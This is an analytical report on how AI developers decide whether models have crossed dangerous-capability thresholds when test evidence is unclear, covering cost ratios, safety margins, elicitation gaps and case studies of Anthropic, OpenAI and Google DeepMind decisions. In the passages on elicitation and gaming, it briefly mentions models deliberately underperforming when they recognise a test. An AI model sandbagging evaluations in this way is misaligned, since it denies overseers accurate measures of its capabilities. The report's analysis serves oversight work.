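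A developer can also calculate what a test is worth. Adding safeguards to Opus 4 at once has an expected cost of 0.64 false alarms. With the second test, the expected cost is 0.36 × 0.05 × 19 for missed crossings plus 0.64 × 0.10 for false alarms, or 0.41, so the test is worth about 0.23 false alarms. If a false alarm costs $20 million (an invented figure), the developer should pay up to about $4.7 million for the test. A perfect test would be worth no more than 0.64 false alarms, or $12.8 million.

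These calculations leave out the time spent waiting for a result. A patient usually goes untreated during that time, but a developer can put safeguards in place during the test and remove them if the model passes. If the safeguards prove unnecessary, the harm is at most that of a false alarm lasting a few weeks or months. Waiting without safeguards risks irreversible harm, so a middle zone like the FDA's, with release first and a trial later, suits only models that the developer can withdraw.

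Anthropic also used three zones for the long virology tasks, but defined them by score rather than by the probability that the model had crossed the threshold. A score of 60% called for more evaluation regardless of how likely a crossing was beforehand.

Doctors do not follow the formula closely. According to de Rooij and colleagues, calculations put the treatment threshold for one form of tuberculosis at about 2% to 3%, but most physicians say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. The first range implies a cost ratio of roughly 30 to 50, and the second a ratio between 1 and 4. Clinicians may weigh a death caused by needless treatment more heavily than a death from untreated disease. Reviewers at an AI company may likewise give extra weight to the harm of blocking a useful model. Writing down the cost ratio before the results arrive would show whether they do.

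### Objections to the rule

The most common complaint is that priors are subjective. In the Opus 4 example, three priors gave chances of 36%, 10% and 0.8% from the same data. But a developer that relies on a confidence interval is still choosing a prior, because it acts as if it held the flat one. It is better to publish the likelihood ratio separately from the prior. This ratio is how much more probable the results would be if the model had crossed the threshold than if it had not, and readers can multiply it by their own prior odds. Kaur proposes that developers report it together with the prior odds and the cost ratio they used. Disagreement about the prior matters most when the data are weak, so it is also a reason to collect more data.

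Another worry is that a catastrophe is so costly that it outweighs everything else. With a cost ratio of a million, the trigger point is a one-in-a-million probability that the model is dangerous, and no feasible test could clear any model that was at all likely to be dangerous. By Kaur's figures, with a cost ratio of 100, even prior odds, and an acceptable failure rate half the dangerous rate, a developer needs 915 clean trials to clear a model if the dangerous rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

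The cost ratio has to include the chance that someone misuses the model and the chance that safeguards stop them, which makes it much smaller than the size of the worst disaster suggests. The number of trials needed also depends on the prior. In Kaur's first case, with the same ratio of 100 but a prior of 1%, two clean trials are enough. Better tests also reduce the number. With the strong elicitation method from Kaur's earlier illustration, three independent failed campaigns meet the standard that otherwise takes 915 trials. If the ratio is still so high that no test could clear the model, the developer should add safeguards instead of paying for more tests.

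A deeper objection is that nobody can put a trustworthy probability on harm that has never happened. Anterola and colleagues concede this for biological weapons, having found too little evidence to set a number. To apply the rule, however, we only need to know which side of the trigger point the probability is on. For Opus 4, with the line at 2.8× and a flat prior, any cost ratio above 2.4 gives the same answer, so people who disagree widely about the cost of a biological attack can still agree on the safeguards. With the line at 5× they could not agree, and a precise-looking calculation would hide how little anyone knew.

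A company can game a public decision rule by choosing the most convenient prior, testing a weaker snapshot of the model, or making little effort to draw out the model's abilities. The last is the most serious, because the confidence interval would not show it. Kaur suggests testing the method on a reference model already known to have the ability. If the method rarely finds the ability there, failing to find it in another model is weak evidence that the ability is absent. This check would not work on a model that underperforms when it recognises a test. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI institutes to register uplift trials securely before data collection begins, which would fix the rule without publishing dangerous details. An unwritten judgement is easier to manipulate than a public rule, since outsiders cannot see when it has changed.

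### Rules that do without probabilities

Some people would rather not use probabilities at all. The precautionary principle, from environmental policy, holds that a lack of full proof is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* (Adelman, 2004) describes both the long-standing allegation that ordinary statistics are biased against preventive standards and the demand that industry prove its products safe.

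The mild form of the precautionary principle agrees with the Bayesian rule whenever the cost ratio is high. The strict form requires safeguards until the developer proves that a model is safe, but it does not specify how much proof is enough, and it ignores the cost of false alarms. *Merging Precaution with Sound Science under the Endangered Species Act* favours precaution but accepts that tolerating false alarms indiscriminately would also be wrong. It recommends tests with a reversed null hypothesis, which make the principle precise because the tester must specify the effect to rule out and the confidence required.

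Minimax is a more exact rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table at the start of this discussion, the worst outcome is 1 with safeguards and R without them, so if R is greater than 1, minimax requires safeguards for every model, regardless of the test results.

Minimax is more useful when applied to the choice of cut-off. For the invented noisy test and a cost ratio of 19, a cut-off of about 45.2 gives the lowest worst-case expected cost. At that cut-off, the developer misses 2.5% of dangerous models and flags 48% of harmless ones. A Bayesian with a prior of 26% would choose the same cut-off. For an early model with a prior of 5%, the Bayesian cut-off is 50, which flags only 16% of harmless models. For a late model with a prior of 50%, it is 42.6, which is stricter than minimax. Minimax is therefore a reasonable fallback for reviewers who cannot agree on a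 prior, as long as none of them thinks the probability of a crossing is much higher than one in four.

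## How wide should the safety margin be?

A developer that waits for a test score to reach the threshold will often act late. The score may be low by chance, a skilled user may get better results from the model than the testers did, and a new model may cross the threshold before the next round of tests. The safety margin is the distance below the threshold at which safeguards start, and it has to allow for all three. Repeating the same test reduces only the chance error.

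### Guard bands

Factories have a similar problem when they check products against a specification. JCGM (2012), a committee that writes international guides on measurement, describes the usual solution in *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment*. The specification limits an item's true value, and the inspector sets a separate limit on its measured value. If the two limits are the same, an item measured exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of being over it. The inspector can lower that chance by also rejecting items measured just inside the specification. The strip of rejected values is called a guard band, and its width is

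w = r × 2u

Here u is the measurement's standard uncertainty, which corresponds to the standard error, and r is usually 1. With a band of two standard errors, an item that only just passes has a 2.3% chance of being over the limit, assuming errors follow a bell curve and the inspector knows nothing else about the item.

The band can also go on the other side of the limit. In one of JCGM's examples, police use a radar with 2% uncertainty on a road with a 100 km/h limit. Officers who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only for readings of 107 km/h or more. That band protects the driver, whereas a developer's margin has to protect the public.

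The table applies a band of two standard errors to the invented test, which has a threshold of 50 and noise of 5 points per run.

| Runs | Standard error | Safeguards start at | Missed crossing, model truly at 50 | False alarm, model truly at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 40 | 2.3% | 84% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 45 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 16 | 1.25 | 47.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

A safety margin of a fixed number of standard errors keeps missed crossings equally rare however noisy the test is, but a noisier test produces more false alarms. The number of standard errors should depend on how much worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm. With a flat prior, two standard errors is appropriate if a missed crossing is about 43 times as bad.

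The safety margin is very wide for a small trial. On the most likely reading of the ± figures in Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, a margin of two standard errors below the 2.8× threshold starts at about 1.55×. Claude Sonnet 4's result was 1.70×, so this rule would have required safeguards for it. The intervals for METR's time horizons commonly extend a factor of two each way, so safeguards would start at half the threshold.

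Guard bands do not cover systematic error. JCGM assumes that the measurer has already corrected for all recognised significant systematic effects. METR's horizons may contain uncorrected systematic errors, because they depend on estimates of how long tasks take people. ErnestScribbler calculates that counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

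### The elicitation gap

An elicitation gap always makes a model look less capable than it is. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a 2,189-question cybersecurity test limited each answer to five tokens. The server running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so it returned an error message for every question. The scoring program read stray letters in the error messages as answers and reported 0.3% accuracy. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. A guard band of two standard errors around the first score would have been about a quarter of a percentage point wide, and adding questions would have made it narrower.

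Success rates from repeated independent attempts can also level off below what the model can do. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard coding tasks. When it made independent attempts and kept the best, it solved 80% of the tasks with a budget of 1,000 tokens and 78% with 5,000. When it could see feedback and revise its work, it solved 58% with 1,000 tokens, 93% with 5,000 and at least 97.8% with 20,000. A tester who used only independent attempts could have mistaken 80% for the model's limit, and comparing the two methods only at 1,000 tokens would have favored the one that did worse at 5,000.

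Estimates of the gap from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a software-repair benchmark with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot. Starace tested five newer models with three scaffolds, the software that organises how a model plans and uses tools. On the harder set of general-assistant tasks, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 points apart for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 points apart for GPT-5.5. The 28-point difference excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and counting those runs as failures halves it. One scaffold also had different tools from the others, which may explain part of the difference. The results did not support Starace's prediction that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models.

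Larger budgets can raise scores too. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens. The models could submit many answers, and in some runs they learned whether each answer was correct. Scores rose substantially in mathematics and cybersecurity, among other areas. Newer models did better at large budgets, so a fixed budget can understate each generation's capability by more than the last. A margin based on last year's gap may be too narrow for this year's model. The paper used simple methods and describes its results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve.

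In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget barely helped one model on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that larger budgets raised success on Cybench, though unevenly, but did not meaningfully improve results on a benchmark of defensive work. Because the gain from a larger budget varies, no single safety margin in points will suit every test.

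A developer can measure the gap for its own tests by running the same tasks with a weak and a strong setup. The 2025 gap between 33% and 62.2% is a factor of 3.3 in odds. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate with the strong setup, but the developer can run only the weak one. If the same factor holds, safeguards should start at a 23% success rate with the weak setup, before any allowance for noise. This conversion is rough because the factor for a dangerous task may differ from the factor for software repair.

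A model may also underperform on purpose. Comparing its scores across tools and budgets does not show by how much, so developers cannot rely on a wider margin to cover the shortfall.

### Progress before the next test

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) over m months. The table compares this with a doubling time of seven months, which is close to the pace from 2019 to 2025.

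| Time until the next test | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 3 months | 1.8× | 1.3× |
| 6 months | 3.2× | 1.8× |
| 12 months | 10× | 3.3× |

At the faster pace, a developer that tests every six months and has a 32-hour threshold should start safeguards when a model reaches about 10 hours, before allowing for any other error. Fithian's reanalysis supports using a factor like this for thresholds of several hours, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length above 30 minutes. But these are mostly software tasks, so a biology threshold needs a separately estimated trend.

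The pace of progress is hard to forecast. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, that forecast already looked much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5. This was growth of 2.4×, while the older trend implied 1.3×. Some of the jump may be noise, since the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, public models had passed 24 hours.

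Progress inside a company may also differ from the public trend. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Six calendar months would then bring about 12 months of progress at the old pace, with a range of 8 to 18 months. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

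### How often developers test

Early policies set testing intervals in advance. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, a model needed a full assessment once its "effective compute", a measure combining training compute and better algorithms, had grown fourfold. It also needed one after six months of improvements in prompting, tools and fine-tuning. Anthropic counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure them directly. It aimed to finish each assessment within about a month.

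The policy also had several buffers. Anthropic left headroom for improvements that a moderately resourced group could make to a stolen or fine-tuned model, and it informally forecast how much test results would rise before the next round of evaluations. If a model was just below a threshold, the company could limit the increase in effective compute to less than fourfold until the stronger safeguards were ready. For automated research, it used the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours as a checkpoint that a model would have to reach before it could reach the threshold.

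With a seven-month doubling time, growth over six months was 1.8×. At the current pace, a developer would have to test every three months to keep growth between tests that low.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and in practice its testing schedule now follows its model releases. The five system cards it published from 28 May to 1 September 2026 came out 24 days apart on average, long enough for task length to grow by about 1.2×. Large human trials cannot keep up with that schedule. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's eight-week trial, and at the current pace task length grows by 1.4× in that time. A researcher on the trial, writing for METR, proposes running such trials every six months and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run on each model. A model that just missed one trial could then go almost eight months without a trial result. Task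 length would grow by about 4.5× in that time, so developers would have to rely on the benchmarks to detect any crossing in between.

### Bias and lag

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* is a theoretical model from 2024 that describes two ways in which testing can fall short. Bias is how far the estimated danger is below the true level. Lag is how long it takes the tests to notice that a system has crossed a threshold. The model makes these assumptions:

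- Danger lies on a single scale, and tests can be ordered along it.
- The tests detect each level of danger at a certain rate, k.
- The estimate is the highest level that any test detects.
- Tests never give false alarms.

If k is constant, the chance that the tests have not detected the crossing by the time the system is d units past the threshold is e^(−k × d).

In the paper's example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger grows by one unit per time step. With a high detection rate (k = 2), the tests detect the crossing after 0.5 steps on average. With a quarter of that rate, they take 1.5 steps and miss the crossing almost 10% of the time. If evaluators have few tests for dangers above level 6, the chance of never detecting the crossing rises to about 10% at the higher rate and 40% at the lower one. If they test only the highest levels, the estimate is far too low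 until the system reaches them, so the danger comes as a surprise. The paper mainly recommends dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers.

The formula also gives a margin, though the paper does not calculate one. For a 95% chance of an alarm before the system reaches the threshold, the alarm level must be 3/k units below the threshold. That is 1.5 units with the good tests and 6 with the weaker ones, which is impossible when the threshold is 5. The detection rates are illustrative, and the model does not show the drawbacks of a wide margin because it has no false alarms.

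### Can a margin be too wide?

Multiplying together the worst case for every part of the margin can make the margin very large. In this invented example, measurement error is a factor of two either way, and the elicitation gap is probably 1.5× but could be 3×. Progress could be twice as fast as the 3.6-month doubling trend, which would mean about a 10× increase in the six months between tests. The worst-case margin is then 2 × 3 × 10, or 60×. For a threshold of 100 hours, safeguards would start at 1.7 hours, a level that models passed in 2025.

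All three worst cases are unlikely to happen together. A more sensible margin counts the expected elicitation gap and the expected progress in full, then combines the uncertainties as the square root of the sum of their squares, on a logarithmic scale. This assumes the uncertainties are independent. The last column shows how long safeguards would be in place before the real crossing if the expected values were right.

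| Time between tests | Worst cases multiplied | Uncertainties combined | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 60× | 22× | 14 months |
| 3 months | 19× | 8× | 9 months |
| 1 month | 9× | 5× | 6 months |

Even with the smaller margins, the trigger may come too early to seem credible. Users would face restrictions on a model that seems harmless, and staff might stop taking the trigger seriously. Critics could also cite Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam finds that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

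A constant gap between benchmarks and real work does not affect the margin, as long as the developer uses the same scale for the threshold and the test. Slower growth would reduce it. If the real doubling time were seven months, the allowance for six months of progress would fall from 3.2× to 1.8×. However, these company figures describe ordinary work by staff, and the margin has to allow for what a determined attacker could do.

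Developers can narrow their margins by testing more often and improving elicitation. They can also use different margins for different actions. METR's lessons from the Active Site trial distinguish between when a company should start developing safeguards and when those safeguards have to work reliably. Safeguards for biology probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company needs a wide margin for starting that work, which doesn't restrict users. It can use a narrower margin for applying the safeguards to a released model, when a false alarm would do users more harm.

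## How have developers decided when the evidence was unclear?

Developers seldom publish a rule for deciding when the evidence is unclear. But each decision puts the burden of proof either on showing that the model crossed the threshold or on showing that it didn't, and that choice shows which error the developer was more willing to risk.

### Opus 4: presume a crossing

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy tied capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are numbered sets of safeguards. A model that crossed the biology threshold needed ASL-3, which included classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, so it applied ASL-3 to that model. It decided that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3.

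In effect, Anthropic presumed that a model had crossed the threshold until the evidence ruled it out, which favours false alarms. The planning trial gives some idea of how strong this presumption was. On the most likely reading of its figures, with a flat prior, Opus 4 had a 36% chance of exceeding the 2.8× line and Sonnet 4 had a 4.7% chance. A developer that relied on this trial alone and applied safeguards only to Opus 4 would be treating a missed crossing as about 2 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Anthropic also had other evidence, so this range is only a rough guide.

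Acting on the presumption was practical for ASL-3. Announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost to the company, but it expected later levels to be much harder. It cited a RAND report that describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". If a developer cannot build the required safeguards, the same presumption would oblige it to stop when a result is unclear.

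### The zone of ambiguity

Version 3.0, published in February 2026, was partly a response to this problem. Anthropic wrote that its pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

Anthropic gives biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

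Anthropic could handle its own uncertainty by adding safeguards. But it had also hoped that a crossing would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, and an unresolved result made a weak case for that. Similarly, in Jeffrey's vaccine example, the same probability is high enough to use a vaccine on monkeys but too low to use it on children. A one-in-three chance of a crossing can justify safeguards on a company's own model without being enough to persuade a legislature.

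The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring a crossing, because reaching the higher thresholds would have required very costly measures or even a pause. GovAI lists this incentive among the company's justifications for the change. Under the decision rule, a costlier false alarm lowers the developer's cost ratio, so the developer requires more evidence of a crossing just as its models become more dangerous.

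Version 3.0 replaced the hard triggers with four things:

- **Commitments that hold whatever rivals do.** Anthropic will keep at least the ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. At the threshold for automated research, it will pursue the relevant goals in its own safety roadmap.
- **Recommendations for the whole industry.** These include a "strong argument", at certain thresholds, that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely.
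- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap.** It sets public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments.
- **Risk Reports every three to six months.** They cover capabilities, threats and safeguards together, and estimate the overall risk.

Anthropic also dropped the language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Declaring a crossing is therefore less of a burden for the company, so it has less reason to deny one. But detecting a crossing also protects the public less. GovAI thought it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises the company would not follow, though it worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

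A Risk Report also lets a developer conclude that risk is low without settling whether a model has crossed a threshold, though that conclusion still needs support. METR (2026) reviewed the first report and did not think it adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. This objection to the argument was not a finding that the risk was high.

### Known weapons and novel weapons

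Version 3.0 split the chemical and biological threshold in two. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Under the wording Anthropic used in September 2026, a model reaches CB-2 if it lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

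The May 2025 presumption about CB-1 has become permanent. In its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold. It had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having passed, and it did the same for Mythos 5.1 because that model was generally more capable. This is reasonable, since a stronger model is unlikely to know less, but it means that CB-1 test results no longer change any decision. The card's summary also omits the uncertainty, stating that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, while the detailed discussion concludes only that it "may" cross the threshold.

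For CB-2 the burden runs the other way. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the line, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it held the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and listed four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying:

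- The model rarely had original ideas.
- It judged strategy poorly.
- It sometimes misreported what earlier research had found.
- It gave unreliable technical estimates.

Under this approach, a model stays below the threshold as long as it has a serious weakness, which makes missed crossings more likely. The testing may have had the same effect, because most of the experts used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, and Anthropic suspected that this version's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than the released model's. Anthropic observed similar weaknesses in the released model, so it kept its verdict, but with modestly less confidence.

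The definition of CB-2 also changed between the two verdicts, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated both this threshold and the one for automated research. Mowshowitz, who reviews AI companies' safety documents, objects in the critique *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new version covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other routes to a novel weapon. The difference matters for a model like Mythos 5, because significant help to a capable team does not meet the September wording if the team still needs its specialists.

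Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic again found the model had not crossed CB-2, and he agrees. According to the system card passages he quotes, teams had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have done it in that time without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new.

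Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. If 15 days is not enough, readers cannot tell whether 30 would be. In April, Anthropic published an expert-rating rule that answered this question for one kind of evidence by stating how many experts would have to give the top score. Without a stated cutoff, each release can look like a small step from the last, and no single step may ever seem large enough to cross the threshold.

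Anthropic was more cautious in its safeguards than in its verdicts. It restricted Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 more tightly than weaker models such as Claude Opus 5, including on biology research that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar approach for the November release, with strong biology safeguards on the general version and access to the other limited to vetted users. So the company treated these models as if they fell between CB-1 and CB-2, although its policy defines no such level.

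### A doubling of the pace of research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has changed more than any other. Under the old policy, a model reached the first of two levels if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the second if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3.0 kept only the second level and defined it as fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

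After the August update, Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that probably comes from automating research. To judge the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

The first condition is easier to assess. Anthropic relies mainly on its own staff's daily use of each model, and also on CoBench, a test in which a model has to find the root cause of problems the company has already solved. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's best internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8%, against the 85% that the company associates with full replacement. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, slightly below the older Mythos Preview at 54.8%. Even if random error explains that dip, 62.8% is far below 85%. METR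 also thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

The second condition is much harder to assess. Anthropic relies partly on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mythos 5.1 scored 162, with a 95% interval from 158 to 169. Mowshowitz equates 1.5 points with about a month of progress, so the interval covers about seven months. Anthropic therefore cannot tell from one model's score whether the pace has doubled, and has to compare trends across many models. It also uses internal measures, many of which it removed from the public Risk Report.

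The public and private versions of that report differ on this point. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97× from one of the private indicators.

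No plausible measurement of research speed can separate 1.97 from 2. Declaring no crossing because the estimate is slightly below the line implies a cost ratio of about 1, which treats a missed crossing as no worse than a false alarm. Yet the Risk Report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, describes a doubling as a "potential early warning" of a far larger danger, a year in which AI progress compounds to the equivalent of a thousandfold scale-up or more. An early warning should come before the evidence is conclusive. METR made a similar point in November, when it agreed that the risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

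METR also estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, without payment, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen people. Most of the team estimated that the pace in October 2026 was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with 1.3 and 3 times as plausible alternatives. The estimate covers well-specified tasks.

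The benchmark part of the estimate was 1.9×, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

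METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic counts only a doubling attributable to AI, so if that guess is right, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the original before AI's share of the increase amounted to a doubling (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

The next table is this report's calculation, not METR's. It assumes a flat prior and a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.2, which roughly matches the upper half of METR's interval.

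| Estimated pace | Chance that the pace has at least doubled | Chance that AI alone has at least doubled it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× (all companies' models included) | 4% | 1% |
| 1.9× (main benchmark analysis) | 40% | 20% |
| 2.0× (METR's overall judgement) | 50% | 28% |

The estimated chance of a crossing ranges from 1% to 50%, depending on the choice of models and whether the wording includes "attributable". Using METR's overall judgement and the stricter wording, the chance is 28%. A developer that declares no crossing at 28% is treating a missed crossing as less than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is low, because the direct consequence of a warning under version 3.0 is that Anthropic must pursue goals it has already published.

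Some arguments support Anthropic's position. Brinsa notes that the company progressed relatively slowly for a period before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it is. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. In informal polls, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very loose evidence, and staff who work 12 times faster do not necessarily improve models 12 times faster.

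Outsiders cannot weigh most of this evidence themselves because METR's report is redacted. Anthropic said the redactions protect information that could help other developers speed up. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

Mowshowitz accepted the other verdicts on Mythos 5.2 but rejected this one. The verdict looks even narrower beside the company's filing of 10 November, which accepted a forecast about future models, whereas the system card required an observed acceleration from the model being assessed. The same threshold can therefore favour false positives or false negatives, depending on which document's standard is applied.

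### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has also presumed that models crossed a threshold. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that can operate a computer, and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The developer applied the same presumption to Astra in August 2026, tightening controls on the model 25 days before confirming that it had crossed the threshold. The presumption worked as intended, because the model was already under stricter controls during the extra tests, instead of staying under weaker ones until there was proof.

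The April 2025 framework that OpenAI applied does not set a confidence level for such decisions, so it allowed OpenAI to take the precaution with Astra but would also have allowed the company not to.

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical levels to give early warning. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind thought a later version might reach the critical level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. The alert threshold acts as a margin, as described in the previous section, but it accepts more false alarms only for the less burdensome part of the response.

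Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, also passed the cyber alert threshold without reaching the critical level, so successive models can remain in the warning zone for a long time. Either the alert threshold is far below the critical one, or the tests for the critical level are not sensitive enough, and the alert alone is not enough to tell which.

### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to regulating error. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter have to define measurable tiers of risk and decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable. They must include a safety margin, which has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

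- how the danger may change, for example because a model's abilities improve after the assessment
- how far the assessment may be wrong, for example because testers did not draw out everything the model can do
- how well the safeguards will work, since users may get round them

These resemble the margin components discussed earlier, with safeguards added. But the code does not set the width of the margin, a confidence level or an acceptable rate of missed crossings. A signatory could comply with a margin of 10% or a factor of ten if it could justify the choice.

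California's SB 53 is less specific. The thresholds it requires developers to describe may have several tiers, but it does not require a margin or any statistical standard. A developer that wrote "we will use our judgement" would be describing its method, though this would tell the public little.

GovAI notes that SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and that the EU code requires safety and security reports broadly similar in content to Anthropic's Risk Reports. Regulators who receive several of these reports could compare how a company handled unclear evidence from one model to the next, although neither SB 53 nor the EU code sets a standard for them to apply.

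### Warning levels or flexible judgement

gentic.news summarises a proposal to add intermediate warning levels below the main thresholds. The argument is that a threshold defined by an extreme ability, such as replacing a world-leading specialist, is almost impossible to prove crossed with the available tests. Unclear evidence then leaves the verdict at "not crossed", which biases determinations towards missed crossings. A lower level would be easier to test for, and reaching it would trigger some response while the main question stayed open.

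The change could be small, as Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5 shows. The company already believed that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and it already applied extra safeguards. It could define a level for models it believes have this capability and require those safeguards at that level. The rule would then apply to the next model, regardless of who was deciding or how close the launch was.

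Defenders of flexible judgement can point out that developers gave Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent, Astra and Mythos 5 stronger safeguards before anyone had proved that the models needed them, and that no pre-set rule was necessary to make the developers cautious. Judgement can also correct a badly defined threshold. Anthropic came to regard specifying safeguards for distant capability levels as "overly rigid", and some of its early levels proved hard to apply.

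Mowshowitz accepts much of this. He expects a leading company to find a way round a threshold that a harmless model has technically crossed, and to act on an obviously risky model that has not crossed one. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release. He still wants companies to honour thresholds as written, because people in a hurry to launch a product will find reasons why a crossing does not count. He would let a company relax a rule on good evidence, but would set a much higher bar when a decision is pending.

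The good record also comes from cases where caution required little sacrifice. ASL-3 was a small burden for Anthropic, and its extra biology restrictions left most users unaffected. The verdict on automated research leaned away from caution, in the area where a company has most to gain from carrying on. Developers have not yet had to judge a case in which an unclear result would stop their most valuable work.

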